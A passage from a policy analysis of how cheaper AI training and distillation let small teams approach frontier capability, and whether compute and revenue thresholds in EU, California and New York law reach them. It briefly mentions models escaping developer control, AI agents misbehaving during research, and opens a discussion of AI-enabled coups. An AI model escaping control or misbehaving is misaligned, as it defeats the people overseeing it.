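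*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is a larger study, covering 809 models. It found that the compute major developers needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold in roughly two years, or about sevenfold a year. When small developers were included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. Some of those small models may owe their scores to distillation, which shifts part of the compute to whoever trained the larger model.

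Suppose a final training run costs $100 million today. Its cost after t years is:

cost = $100 million ÷ (a × h)^t

Here a is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and h is the yearly gain in calculations per dollar. The table uses h = 1.4, the value Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, chose from past trends.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
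|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $36 million | $13 million | $4.6 million |
| 3-fold | $24 million | $5.7 million | $1.3 million |
| 10-fold | $7.1 million | $510,000 | $36,000 |
| 20-fold | $3.6 million | $130,000 | $4,600 |

After three years, a well-funded start-up could afford the run at the slowest of these rates, and a hobbyist could afford it at the tenfold rate. The table leaves out experiments, which took most of the R&D compute even at Z.ai and MiniMax, and it assumes that a chip shortage doesn't push up rental prices.

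The lowest figures are also doubtful because some methods save much more compute in large runs than in small ones. Epoch AI reports that a modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older kind of network in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a saving of more than 20,000 times. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than hardware did. So as a target takes less compute to reach, each further saving may be smaller. Nobody knows how soon this would slow a real project, since even $36,000 buys about 10^22 FLOP, far more than the largest experiments in that study used.

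### Magic's half-million-dollar run

In September 2026 Magic reported an unusually large reduction in training compute. One of its runs matched DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model at predicting code using 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 9.7 × 10^24 for DeepSeek's. Magic estimates the reduction at about 50-fold, based on a curve it fitted to runs of several sizes.

The main comparisons all measure bits per byte on text that Magic kept out of its training data. The text included private code from Magic and other start-ups, recent research papers with few citations, and worked solutions to private mathematics problems. The estimated saving was 48-fold for code, 45-fold for papers and 127-fold for mathematics. Magic focuses on coding and AI research, and gave less priority to subjects such as local news and facts about well-known people.

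Magic's model predicted text as well as DeepSeek's base model but was less useful than DeepSeek's finished model, V4 Pro. After a short round of reinforcement learning, Magic's model solved 31% of a set of hard competition problems, while V4 Pro solved 65%. DeepSeek had presumably spent far more on reinforcement learning, so the gap is probably weak evidence about Magic's pretraining. A larger Magic model, which cost about $4 million to pretrain, solved 72%.

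The $0.5 million also excludes the cost of finding the recipe. Magic had already trained three full-size models since late 2024, which together used about 40 times as much compute as the matching run. That compute would cost $16 million to $20 million at Magic's current prices. Magic also tested each proposed change on three models of different sizes, and the final gain came from tens of changes. Magic hasn't published the recipe, so another team can't yet repeat the run for $0.5 million.

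A 50-fold difference in compute efficiency between two developers is large but has precedent. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, while DeepSeek used it only 2.3 times as efficiently. Even within one company, some models used compute about 40 times as efficiently as others. A small team can therefore be years ahead of or behind the average rate, depending on how good it is.

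### How followers save

Most followers rely more on other people's discoveries than on their own. They learn about these from published papers and from researchers who change jobs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Working from limited public information, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release.

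Knowing that a goal is reachable also helps, because a team can then keep going after failures that might otherwise persuade it to give up. When OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, it revealed little about its methods. Several other laboratories still had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1, its reasoning model, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

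Distillation goes further, because the follower copies some of the ability itself. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. Epoch AI compares their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which guessing scores about 25%:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
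| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smaller models distilled from R1 kept most of its skill at mathematics but lost much of its scientific knowledge. Distillation can therefore copy a narrow skill with very little compute, but it is less effective at copying everything a model can do. Epoch AI guesses that it cuts the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, and the compute needed for particular skills by far more.

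Distillation can also be cheap in absolute terms. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to distill it. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which would cost less than $2,000 at $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation. Generating the tokens costs extra.

This kind of further training may need very few people, because the open-weight model's developer has already done the pretraining and others have written the software. Thomson Reuters used far more people, but it was also developing new methods. Hugging Face's *Compute and Competition in AI* (2026) found that training a wide range of smaller and specialized models cost between a few thousand dollars and a few tens of millions.

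These shortcuts depend on the leaders' choices, because a follower can't distill a private model or adapt unpublished weights. Mirendil-Base was built without distillation, but pretraining it from scratch cost up to $10 million.

### How far behind the free models are

On Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. This is slightly more than the three months measured in October 2025 (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*).

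Open-weight models probably lag by more than four months in practical ability. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, deliberately or not, and this seems to raise the scores of open-weight models more than those of closed ones. The comparisons also leave out the stronger models that the leading companies haven't released. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, a skill that few developers are likely to train for.

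Running a model takes hardware too. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, though small models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks. The strongest open-weight models don't fit on such a card. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the German AI news site KIberblick, reports that Z.ai's model needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, nearly seven times what the card has. Three rented data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each could just hold it for about $6 an hour, which a company of five could easily afford but most hobbyists could not.

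### Do small budgets catch up?

The falling costs and short lags have led some researchers to expect small developers to draw level with the largest. Gundlach and colleagues call models with a small, fixed budget "meek" and argue that they will converge on the leaders. They start from a scaling law, an equation for how the loss falls as effective compute C rises:

loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

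No amount of compute takes the loss below 1.7, and each further reduction takes more compute than the last. In one example, two developers each spend $1,000 on their first model. One spends the same amount on every later model, while the other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms.

The leader's advantage in loss grows for a little over three years, to about 0.20, and then shrinks. After ten years the leader spends more than $300 million on each model, yet its loss is only about 0.09 lower. After twenty years the gap is about 0.01. The timing of the peak depends heavily on the scaling law, since an older version puts it at about ten years.

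Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in ability. Very little ordinary text involves arithmetic, so a model that has learned to add may have almost the same average loss as one that hasn't. They are also unsure whether their argument applies to reinforcement learning, which can teach a model things that aren't in human text.

A year later, some of the same researchers made the objection more precise in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right. The gap usually doesn't close on a measure without a limit. Which result applies can depend on which measure someone chooses for the same skill.

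Suppose that a task consists of many steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model with error rate ε per step has an even chance of finishing a task of this length:

steps ≈ 0.69 ÷ ε

If a small developer's model makes a mistake in 0.1% of steps and a leader's in 0.01%, a user who checks every step would barely notice the difference. But the first model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 690 steps without a mistake, while the second has the same chance on a task of about 6,900 steps. That difference matters a great deal to someone who wants an agent to work alone for a week.

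Large developers can also use the efficiencies that help small ones. They read the same papers, hire from the same companies and gain more from methods that work best at scale. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying and distillation can fully make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier models' performance to training compute. In their data, the training compute of the best-scoring models grew almost 5,000-fold, while shared improvements in algorithms contributed a factor of 7.5.

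That is strong evidence against a small team catching the leaders, but the team could still reach a level the leaders passed two years ago. A model good enough to translate a contract remains good enough when someone else builds a better model. The same is true of a model good enough to help with a crime, unless defences improve.

### How long defenders had

Cyberattacks are the best-documented case. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks on software without human help, and gave it only to selected organizations that protect important software. Those organizations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Less than five months after the announcement, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues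 consider strong at the same kind of work.

GLM-5.3 probably isn't as capable as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that it trailed the closed frontier by six to seven months. Counted back from its August release, that gap would place it at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. By Z.ai's own figures, it finds vulnerabilities about as well as the best publicly available closed models but is worse at exploiting them. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in stressing the danger, but Z.ai itself held back the weights for two weeks because the model had become better at finding vulnerabilities than planned.

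In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lag for two slightly older open-weight models. The models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. One of the tests was a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No defenders responded to the attack, so real targets could be harder.

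AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. How much this time helps depends on whether defenders fix software faults as well as find them, and whether users install the fixes. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. A developer can withdraw a closed model or block a customer, but nobody can recall weights once people have copied them.

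Fogelson and colleagues distinguish harms that mostly depend on reaching a fixed level of capability from those that depend on outpacing an active opponent whose models are also improving. Small groups will probably be able to cause the first kind eventually, while the second may remain easier for whoever has the most compute.

### A new method that needs little compute

So far, costs have fallen within one broad approach, training large neural networks on enormous amounts of data. A different method might need so little compute that a small group could lead with it. In a 2008 debate, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a small project could find a few deep insights and pull far ahead of everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson replied that progress usually comes from many modest innovations by many organizations, which trade and copy them, so a small group is unlikely to outrun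 the rest of the world.

The growth of the large laboratories since then looks more like Hanson's picture than Yudkowsky's. But in *Foom & Doom* (2025), the researcher Steven Byrnes argued that this pattern may not last. Byrnes expects a learning method closer to the human brain's to eventually replace today's language models. Brains learn from far less data than language models and run on about 20 watts, so an efficient method must exist. Byrnes thinks something like a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train such a system to human level, and that getting from the first promising results to superintelligence might take at most 30 person-years of research.

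If that is right, most of the cost and delay estimates above would not apply, because they describe language models. The brain is good evidence that efficient learning is possible, but weaker evidence that a few people can work out how it happens. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce brains, and neuroscientists still don't know how brains learn.

The history of AI research gives further reasons for doubt. Epoch AI thinks large gains at a fixed level of compute are probably hard to find, since many capable researchers have looked for them. At 10^18 FLOP, efficiency has doubled only about every 13 months, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, and almost all of that gain came from the switch to Transformers. Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, developed many of the most important methods, including the Transformer and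 reasoning models.

Researchers at large companies were mostly looking for methods that improve with scale, so they could have missed one that doesn't need scale. The Transformer paper had only eight authors, which suggests a few people can make the central discovery even when exploiting it takes thousands of chips. AI agents could help a small group test more ideas, but they have so far been poor at inventing methods, and large companies can run many more agents.

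A large company could also copy a cheap new method and run it on far more hardware, so the people who discovered it would keep their lead only while they kept it secret or improved it faster than anyone else. Secrecy would be possible under Byrnes's estimate, since ten people could do 30 person-years of research in three years without buying enough chips to attract attention.

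## Whether compute and revenue thresholds would reach a small team

Most laws on frontier AI identify developers by their compute use and revenue, and none of the main ones is based on the number of employees. A company that used agents to cut its staff from 5,000 to 50 would keep all its legal duties as long as its training runs and revenue stayed above the thresholds. A team falls outside the rules if it trains with little compute or earns little. Such a team could still build a dangerous model if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling.

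### Why lawmakers chose compute

According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), when larger pretraining runs drove most AI progress, regulators could track chips and energy to see who was scaling up. They could also use a run's compute to predict roughly what the run would produce. Few companies could get enough chips, so there were few developers to watch.

Before training, when there is no model to test, a developer also knows how much compute it plans to use. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and technological change can make a rule based on a proxy useless or even harmful. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls this the "governance misspecification problem" and includes compute thresholds among the proxies to examine.

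### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has two levels of duty for general-purpose models. To decide which models qualify, the Commission looks for at least 10^23 FLOP of training compute, the ability to generate language, images or video, and competence at a wide range of tasks, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The compute figure is only a guide, so a model below it can qualify if it is general enough, and one above it that only forecasts the weather probably doesn't. Developers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, follow copyright rules and publish a summary of the training content, according to the compliance guide *EU AI Act*.

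Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the legal test as of July 2026. Regulators presume that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. On its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, the Commission can also designate a model that used less if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. INNOQ's *General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Models* reproduces the criteria from an annex to the Act, and they include benchmark results and the number of users.

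The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were then making. It acknowledges that this could change, and the Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers who adapt someone else's model become, as a rule of thumb, the provider of a new model if their changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Distilling R1's answers into a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. Even if the original model had used only 10^23 FLOP, the limit would be about 40 times the compute needed for the distillation. A small team that fine-tunes an open-weight model will therefore almost always stay below the limit.

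The Act also covers only models that developers place on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A team could train a very capable model and use it privately to design the next one, probably without having any obligations under the Act while it did so.

### California and New York

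California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has a compute threshold ten times as high. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Anyone who has started training such a model and intends to use that much compute is already a frontier developer.

A frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, with details such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It can't make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety employees who report such risks.

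The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, through a weapon, an autonomous crime or a loss of control. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Only they face the Act's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

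The revenue test includes affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. Google therefore couldn't avoid the heavier duties by moving its best researchers into a five-person subsidiary. But a minority stake in an independent start-up doesn't normally give an investor control, so the start-up wouldn't normally have to count the investor's revenue. Google, for example, took part in Mirendil's $1 billion funding round, which valued the start-up at $5 billion according to press reports that MoveTheNeedle.news cites.

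New York's RAISE Act first used a test that didn't depend on revenue and would have reached well-funded start-ups. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that a developer of frontier models counted as large if it had spent more than $100 million in total on compute. In the original text, published by the New York State Senate, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its own compute cost more than $5 million.

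Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 but objected that its obligations were too broad and not specific enough. She signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports.

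The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It keeps California's compute threshold but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Large developers must register with the state's financial regulator every two years, and private ones must name every owner of at least 5% of the company. The Act exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities but covers individuals, so one person with enough chips could be a frontier developer.

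These laws mainly require developers to publish their safety practices and follow them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* argues that no existing law requires those practices to be adequate. The advocacy group has an interest in stricter rules, but the texts of the laws largely support this claim. If a small team crossed the revenue threshold, the public would learn more about its safety plans but would have no guarantee that they were adequate.

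### The White House accord

The federal government has mostly relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three.

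President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legal duties. In December the six companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

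A start-up that hasn't signed the accord has no obligations under it. If it wanted to follow the accord anyway, it could hire an auditor, but five people who all build the model would struggle to form a separate team to check it.

The administration may also be using a more forceful method. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* asserts that the administration regularly prevents companies from releasing frontier models, based on criteria it hasn't specified. In principle, officials could do the same to a tiny company, but they would have to know about its model before it was released.

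### What $10 million buys

Mirendil spent less than $10 million on compute for its coding model. If it had rented Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, and each had performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the most it could have used is:

$10 million ÷ $2 = 5 million chip-hours

5 million × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 72% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 7% of California's, even if the whole budget went into a single run. This estimate assumes about 40% utilisation, which is good for pretraining. At 25%, the total is 4.5 × 10^24. The final run was probably smaller than either figure, because the budget covered more than that run. But the company hasn't disclosed its training compute, and it may have used faster or cheaper chips.

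The table shows roughly what a single run at each threshold would cost under the same assumptions.

| Training compute | What it triggers | Cost at 40% utilisation | Cost at 25% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU guide for a general-purpose model | $140,000 | $225,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU presumption of systemic risk | $14 million | $22 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | Frontier model in California and New York | $139 million | $225 million |

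Mirendil-Base is well above the lowest threshold. If Mirendil offered it in the EU, the lighter duties might apply, depending on whether a model that specializes in code counts as general-purpose. The rules in California and New York wouldn't cover it. Mirendil wouldn't meet the revenue test in 2026 either, because it was too new to have earned $500 million in 2025.

The largest of Mirendil's next models, Mirendil-Base-XL, could exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It has 2 to 10 trillion parameters, but Mirendil hasn't said how many are active for each token, which largely determines the compute. If, hypothetically, 100 billion were active and the model trained on 20 trillion tokens, the run would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold and far below California's. Other realistic assumptions could put the result on either side of the EU's threshold.

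Other efficient developers are also close to the EU's threshold or far below it. Pretraining DeepSeek's V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold. Post-training also counts towards the total, so the finished model may be over. Magic used 1.6% of the threshold to train a model that predicted code as well as DeepSeek's base model. A regulator relying on compute alone could have given the two models very different duties.

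Cheaper chips and better algorithms affect a fixed compute threshold in opposite ways. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as many calculations each year, the $14 million run will cost about $10 million a year later, so more small developers will cross 10^25 FLOP. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer FLOP, so increasingly capable models will fall below the threshold. If the faster estimates of algorithmic progress are right, the effect of better algorithms is much larger. Both trends reduce the reach of a threshold in dollars, like New York's original $100 million, because they lower the cost of training a model of a given capability.

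### Twenty people with a billion dollars

A small team can also have a lot of compute. Suppose twenty people raise money from investors, spend $1 billion in a year renting chips, and have almost no revenue. At 40% utilisation they could perform about 7 × 10^26 operations, seven times California's threshold. But the threshold applies to each model, and most R&D compute goes to experiments.

To cross 10^26 FLOP, the team would have to spend 14% of its budget on one model at 40% utilisation, or 22% at the lower rate. In 2024, OpenAI spent 9.6% of its R&D compute money on all its final training runs combined. A twenty-person team with a billion-dollar research programme that divided its money the same way would stay below the threshold and have no duties under California's law. The table compares that team with one that spends $300 million on its final run.

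| | $100 million final run (about 7 × 10^25 FLOP) | $300 million final run (about 2 × 10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties once the model is on the EU market | The same |
| California's SB 53 | None | Basic report, incident reports and honest statements; no risk framework and no civil penalties |
| New York's original RAISE Act | None | Duties of a large developer |
| New York's amended RAISE Act | None | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports |
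| White House accord | None unless it signs | None unless it signs |

The EU has the strictest rule for this team because it applies regardless of revenue. The team could avoid the systemic-risk duties by staying out of the European market. In California, the heavier duties wouldn't apply immediately after the model's release, even if it sold extremely well. A company that earned nothing in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028 would first count as large in 2029.

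Keeping the model private might leave even less oversight. If the team doesn't release the model, California doesn't require a transparency report, and without $500 million in revenue, the team also doesn't have to tell the state about the risks of using the model internally. It would still have to report critical safety incidents. A private model is less likely to help an outside criminal, but it can still be stolen or escape its developer's control, and the twenty people might use it to build a stronger one.

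The revenue test is defensible because auditors can verify revenue, and companies with a lot of it can afford lawyers and evaluators and tend to have many users who could be harmed if a model went wrong. But those reasons justify exempting a start-up with a modest budget much better than one with a billion dollars. New York's original test distinguished between the two, and lawmakers could restore it without covering Mirendil-Base.

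### Lower thresholds

The simplest response to cheaper training is to lower the compute threshold. A California threshold of 10^25 operations would cover the billion-dollar team, however it divided its budget, and would still exempt most academic projects.

Lowering the compute threshold to keep covering a fixed dangerous capability wouldn't work for long if the compute needed for that capability fell tenfold a year. A model that took 10^26 FLOP at first would need only 10^23 three years later. A run of that size costs at most $225,000 at today's prices, so the rule would apply to a large number of companies, universities and hobbyists. Nearly all of them would be building something harmless, and a regulator reading their paperwork could easily miss the few who weren't. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, it would be about 4 × 10^24 FLOP after three years, which is a much more manageable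 threshold. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth for a particular capability.

No usable threshold would cover distillation that costs less than $2,000. New York's original distillation clause started at $5 million and imposed duties only on developers who had already spent $100 million on frontier models. A start-up whose only project was a $6 million distillation would have been exempt.

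Lower thresholds make more sense for some kinds of data. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Current state laws cover only models with broad training data and general abilities, so a specialized biology model is not covered however much compute it uses. This gap could matter more if Mirendil's methods spread. 杨 reports that the company expects teams in fields such as biomedicine to train foundation models on their own data without being experts in pretraining.

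### Tests of capability

A rule could instead apply to any model that passes a capability test, such as one for hacking, regardless of who built it or how. This comes closest to measuring the danger. The EU already has a version of this rule, because the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used less than 10^25 FLOP.

However, developers can measure a model's skill only once its weights exist, and by then an employee or an intruder could copy them. Developers can't always predict the test results either, as Z.ai found with GLM-5.3. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights, but a small team in a hurry might have kept to its schedule.

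Regulators would also find it hard to enforce testing on developers they don't know about. The Commission's scientific panel can raise an alert only about a model it knows exists. Developers could also test badly on purpose, or honestly underestimate what users will achieve by adding tools or further training. California's law directs officials who review its definitions to prefer criteria that are simple, verifiable by outsiders and usable by developers before training. Compute meets those conditions much better than capability does.

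Regulators could require developers above a fairly low compute threshold to run a short set of standard tests, and impose the expensive duties only on those whose models had worrying results. This would suit a small team, which could pay for a few days of testing but not for a compliance department. It would still miss most distilled models, and regulators would have to revise the tests often to stop developers from tuning models to them.

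### Research budgets and cloud customers

Counting all R&D compute would capture the billion-dollar budget rather than only the $100 million final run. It would also suit a small team whose agents do the work of several hundred researchers, because the compute used to run those agents indicates the size of the operation better than payroll does.

However, R&D compute is difficult to define. A company can describe the same chip-hour as research, product testing or customer service, and even researchers with financial documents have had trouble separating these. An annual total also doesn't measure danger, since a company might spend $1 billion on video-generation experiments and never build a model that could help an attacker. Mirendil's approach would fall below this threshold too, because its $10 million already included the experiments.

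Cloud companies could help find well-funded developers that have no revenue or public profile. They know which customers rent thousands of chips, and they would easily notice a team renting 57,000 for a year. A law could require them to verify these customers' identities and report the largest jobs. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind for foreign customers in January 2024.

A $10 million project is less conspicuous. It needs about 2,000 chips for three and a half months, and a customer could equally want that many for drug discovery or visual effects. The cloud company knows how many chips a customer has and for how long, but not necessarily how efficiently they run. The project's 5 million H100-hours would amount to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP if the chips ran at full theoretical speed, so a provider that reported every customer who might exceed 10^25 FLOP would report this one.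 The customer could avoid being reported by splitting the work between two providers, though training one model across two clouds is awkward. It could also buy its own chips or rent them in a country without the rule.

Such checks would give cloud companies, some of which build frontier models themselves, a reason to examine their competitors' work. A law could limit this by requiring cloud companies to collect only the customer's identity and the amount of compute, and by letting a regulator rather than the cloud company ask what the compute is for.

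### Regulating the developer instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Ball co-wrote it before joining the White House's science and technology office.

There are good reasons to regulate the company as a whole. A developer may train several specialist models, merge them and distil the result, which makes it hard to tell how much compute went into any one model. Some risks also come from how a company works. Thieves might steal its unreleased weights, or its AI agents might misbehave while doing research, before there is a finished model to regulate. Rules for the company can require good security from the start. California's law already does some of this by requiring developers' risk frameworks to cover cybersecurity and internal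 use.

Whether an entity-based rule would reach a small team depends on how it measures size. A revenue threshold would miss a team of twenty people with a billion dollars, while a research-spending threshold would include them. Headcount would be the worst measure, because a company could fall below the threshold by replacing staff with AI agents even as its models became more powerful. None of these tests would reach someone like Mirendil's lone researcher working independently with $10 million.

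Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is explicitly about large developers, so leaving out small ones is partly the purpose. That is reasonable if the most serious dangers arise at the frontier, where even a small team would need a great deal of money. It works less well if a dangerous capability that first appears at the frontier becomes cheap to build two years later. A rule about uses would at least apply to everyone, because hacking a hospital is illegal however much the attacker's model cost. But authorities might enforce it only after an attack, and by then nobody could recall an open-weight model.

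Lawfare published a 2026 proposal for a self-regulatory organization that all frontier developers would have to join. Its rules would have the force of law, and members could appeal first to a supervising government agency and then to the courts. Such a body could probably revise a threshold faster than a legislature. The usual objections are that the industry would capture it or that its rules would stifle development. A start-up might suffer from both if the largest members wrote rules that only they could afford to follow. Someone would still have to define "frontier developer." The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that most people in the debate agree that the most advanced systems need their own category, but the terms they use for it differ in meaning.

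### Limits on research

If Byrnes is right that a new learning method could reach human level on something like a gaming graphics card, none of these measures would identify its developers, who would use ordinary computers, spend little and perhaps have no product. A government could then try to restrict the research itself, for example by licensing work on certain methods or forbidding people to publish techniques that greatly reduce training compute.

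This is the only remedy that deals directly with falling compute requirements, but it would be extremely difficult to carry out. A technique that makes a dangerous model cheaper also makes a medical model cheaper, and researchers often don't know how much a method will save until they try it at several sizes. Inspectors would have to judge ideas and small experiments, which are much easier to hide than a data centre. In the United States, restrictions on publishing could also conflict with the First Amendment, since a federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that it protects computer source code.

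A ban on publication would slow small teams down, because followers depend heavily on published methods. But even if everyone obeyed it, the ban would also make it harder for regulators to know when their thresholds had become obsolete. Magic has kept its recipe secret for its own reasons, so outsiders can't tell how many other developers could repeat its half-million-dollar run.

For now, the case for strict limits on research is weak, because it depends on a method that nobody has demonstrated and the limits would harm ordinary science immediately. Evidence that a small group had matched a frontier model with a few graphics cards would make the case stronger.

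### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of these criticisms. A threshold is an easy way to decide which developers a regulator should examine first, and it doesn't have to identify every dangerous model. The EU's rule works this way in principle. Crossing 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that the developer can contest, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

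Thresholds that cover only the leading companies can also help defenders prepare for what small teams will do. New capabilities have usually appeared first at companies with a great deal of compute, and open-weight models have followed some months later. Tests and incident reports from those companies can therefore warn defenders about what small groups will soon have. Defenders would get no such warning if the companies didn't report what they found, or if a small team discovered a dangerous capability first.

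An AI company with 20 employees and a 10^26 FLOP model has the same basic duties in California as one with 5,000, and any further duties depend on its revenue, so a small headcount alone doesn't undermine this defence either. AI assistance weakens the thresholds only to the extent that it lets people reach dangerous capabilities with less compute or without a large business. Agents that debug training code have little effect of this kind. The effect would be large if agents found much more efficient methods, but agents working alone have so far been better at tuning methods than inventing them.

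The bigger weakness concerns developers below the threshold. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The law provides for a yearly review of its definitions, with the first due by 1 January 2027, but it instructs reviewers to keep the definitions aimed at the frontier and at developers with ample resources. If reviewers follow that instruction closely, they could recommend raising the compute threshold as the largest training runs grow, even while the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

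## Employees as a check on AI companies

A company that needs thousands of skilled people has to keep most of them willing to work there. Employees can refuse a task, resign, join a competitor or tell the public what they have seen. No law gives them a vote on whether to release a model or sign a military contract, but executives know that ignoring them can hurt the company. If AI agents did the work instead, a company could keep operating even if its staff objected.

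How much it would matter to lose employees as a check depends on how well they restrain AI companies now. Staff have occasionally forced a company to reverse a decision, but in the clearest case the decision came from a board that was itself meant to be a check.

### From replaceable staff to a seizure of power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar took the argument furthest in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which examines how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take control of a country. They start from the fact that even dictators have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to run ministries, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse.

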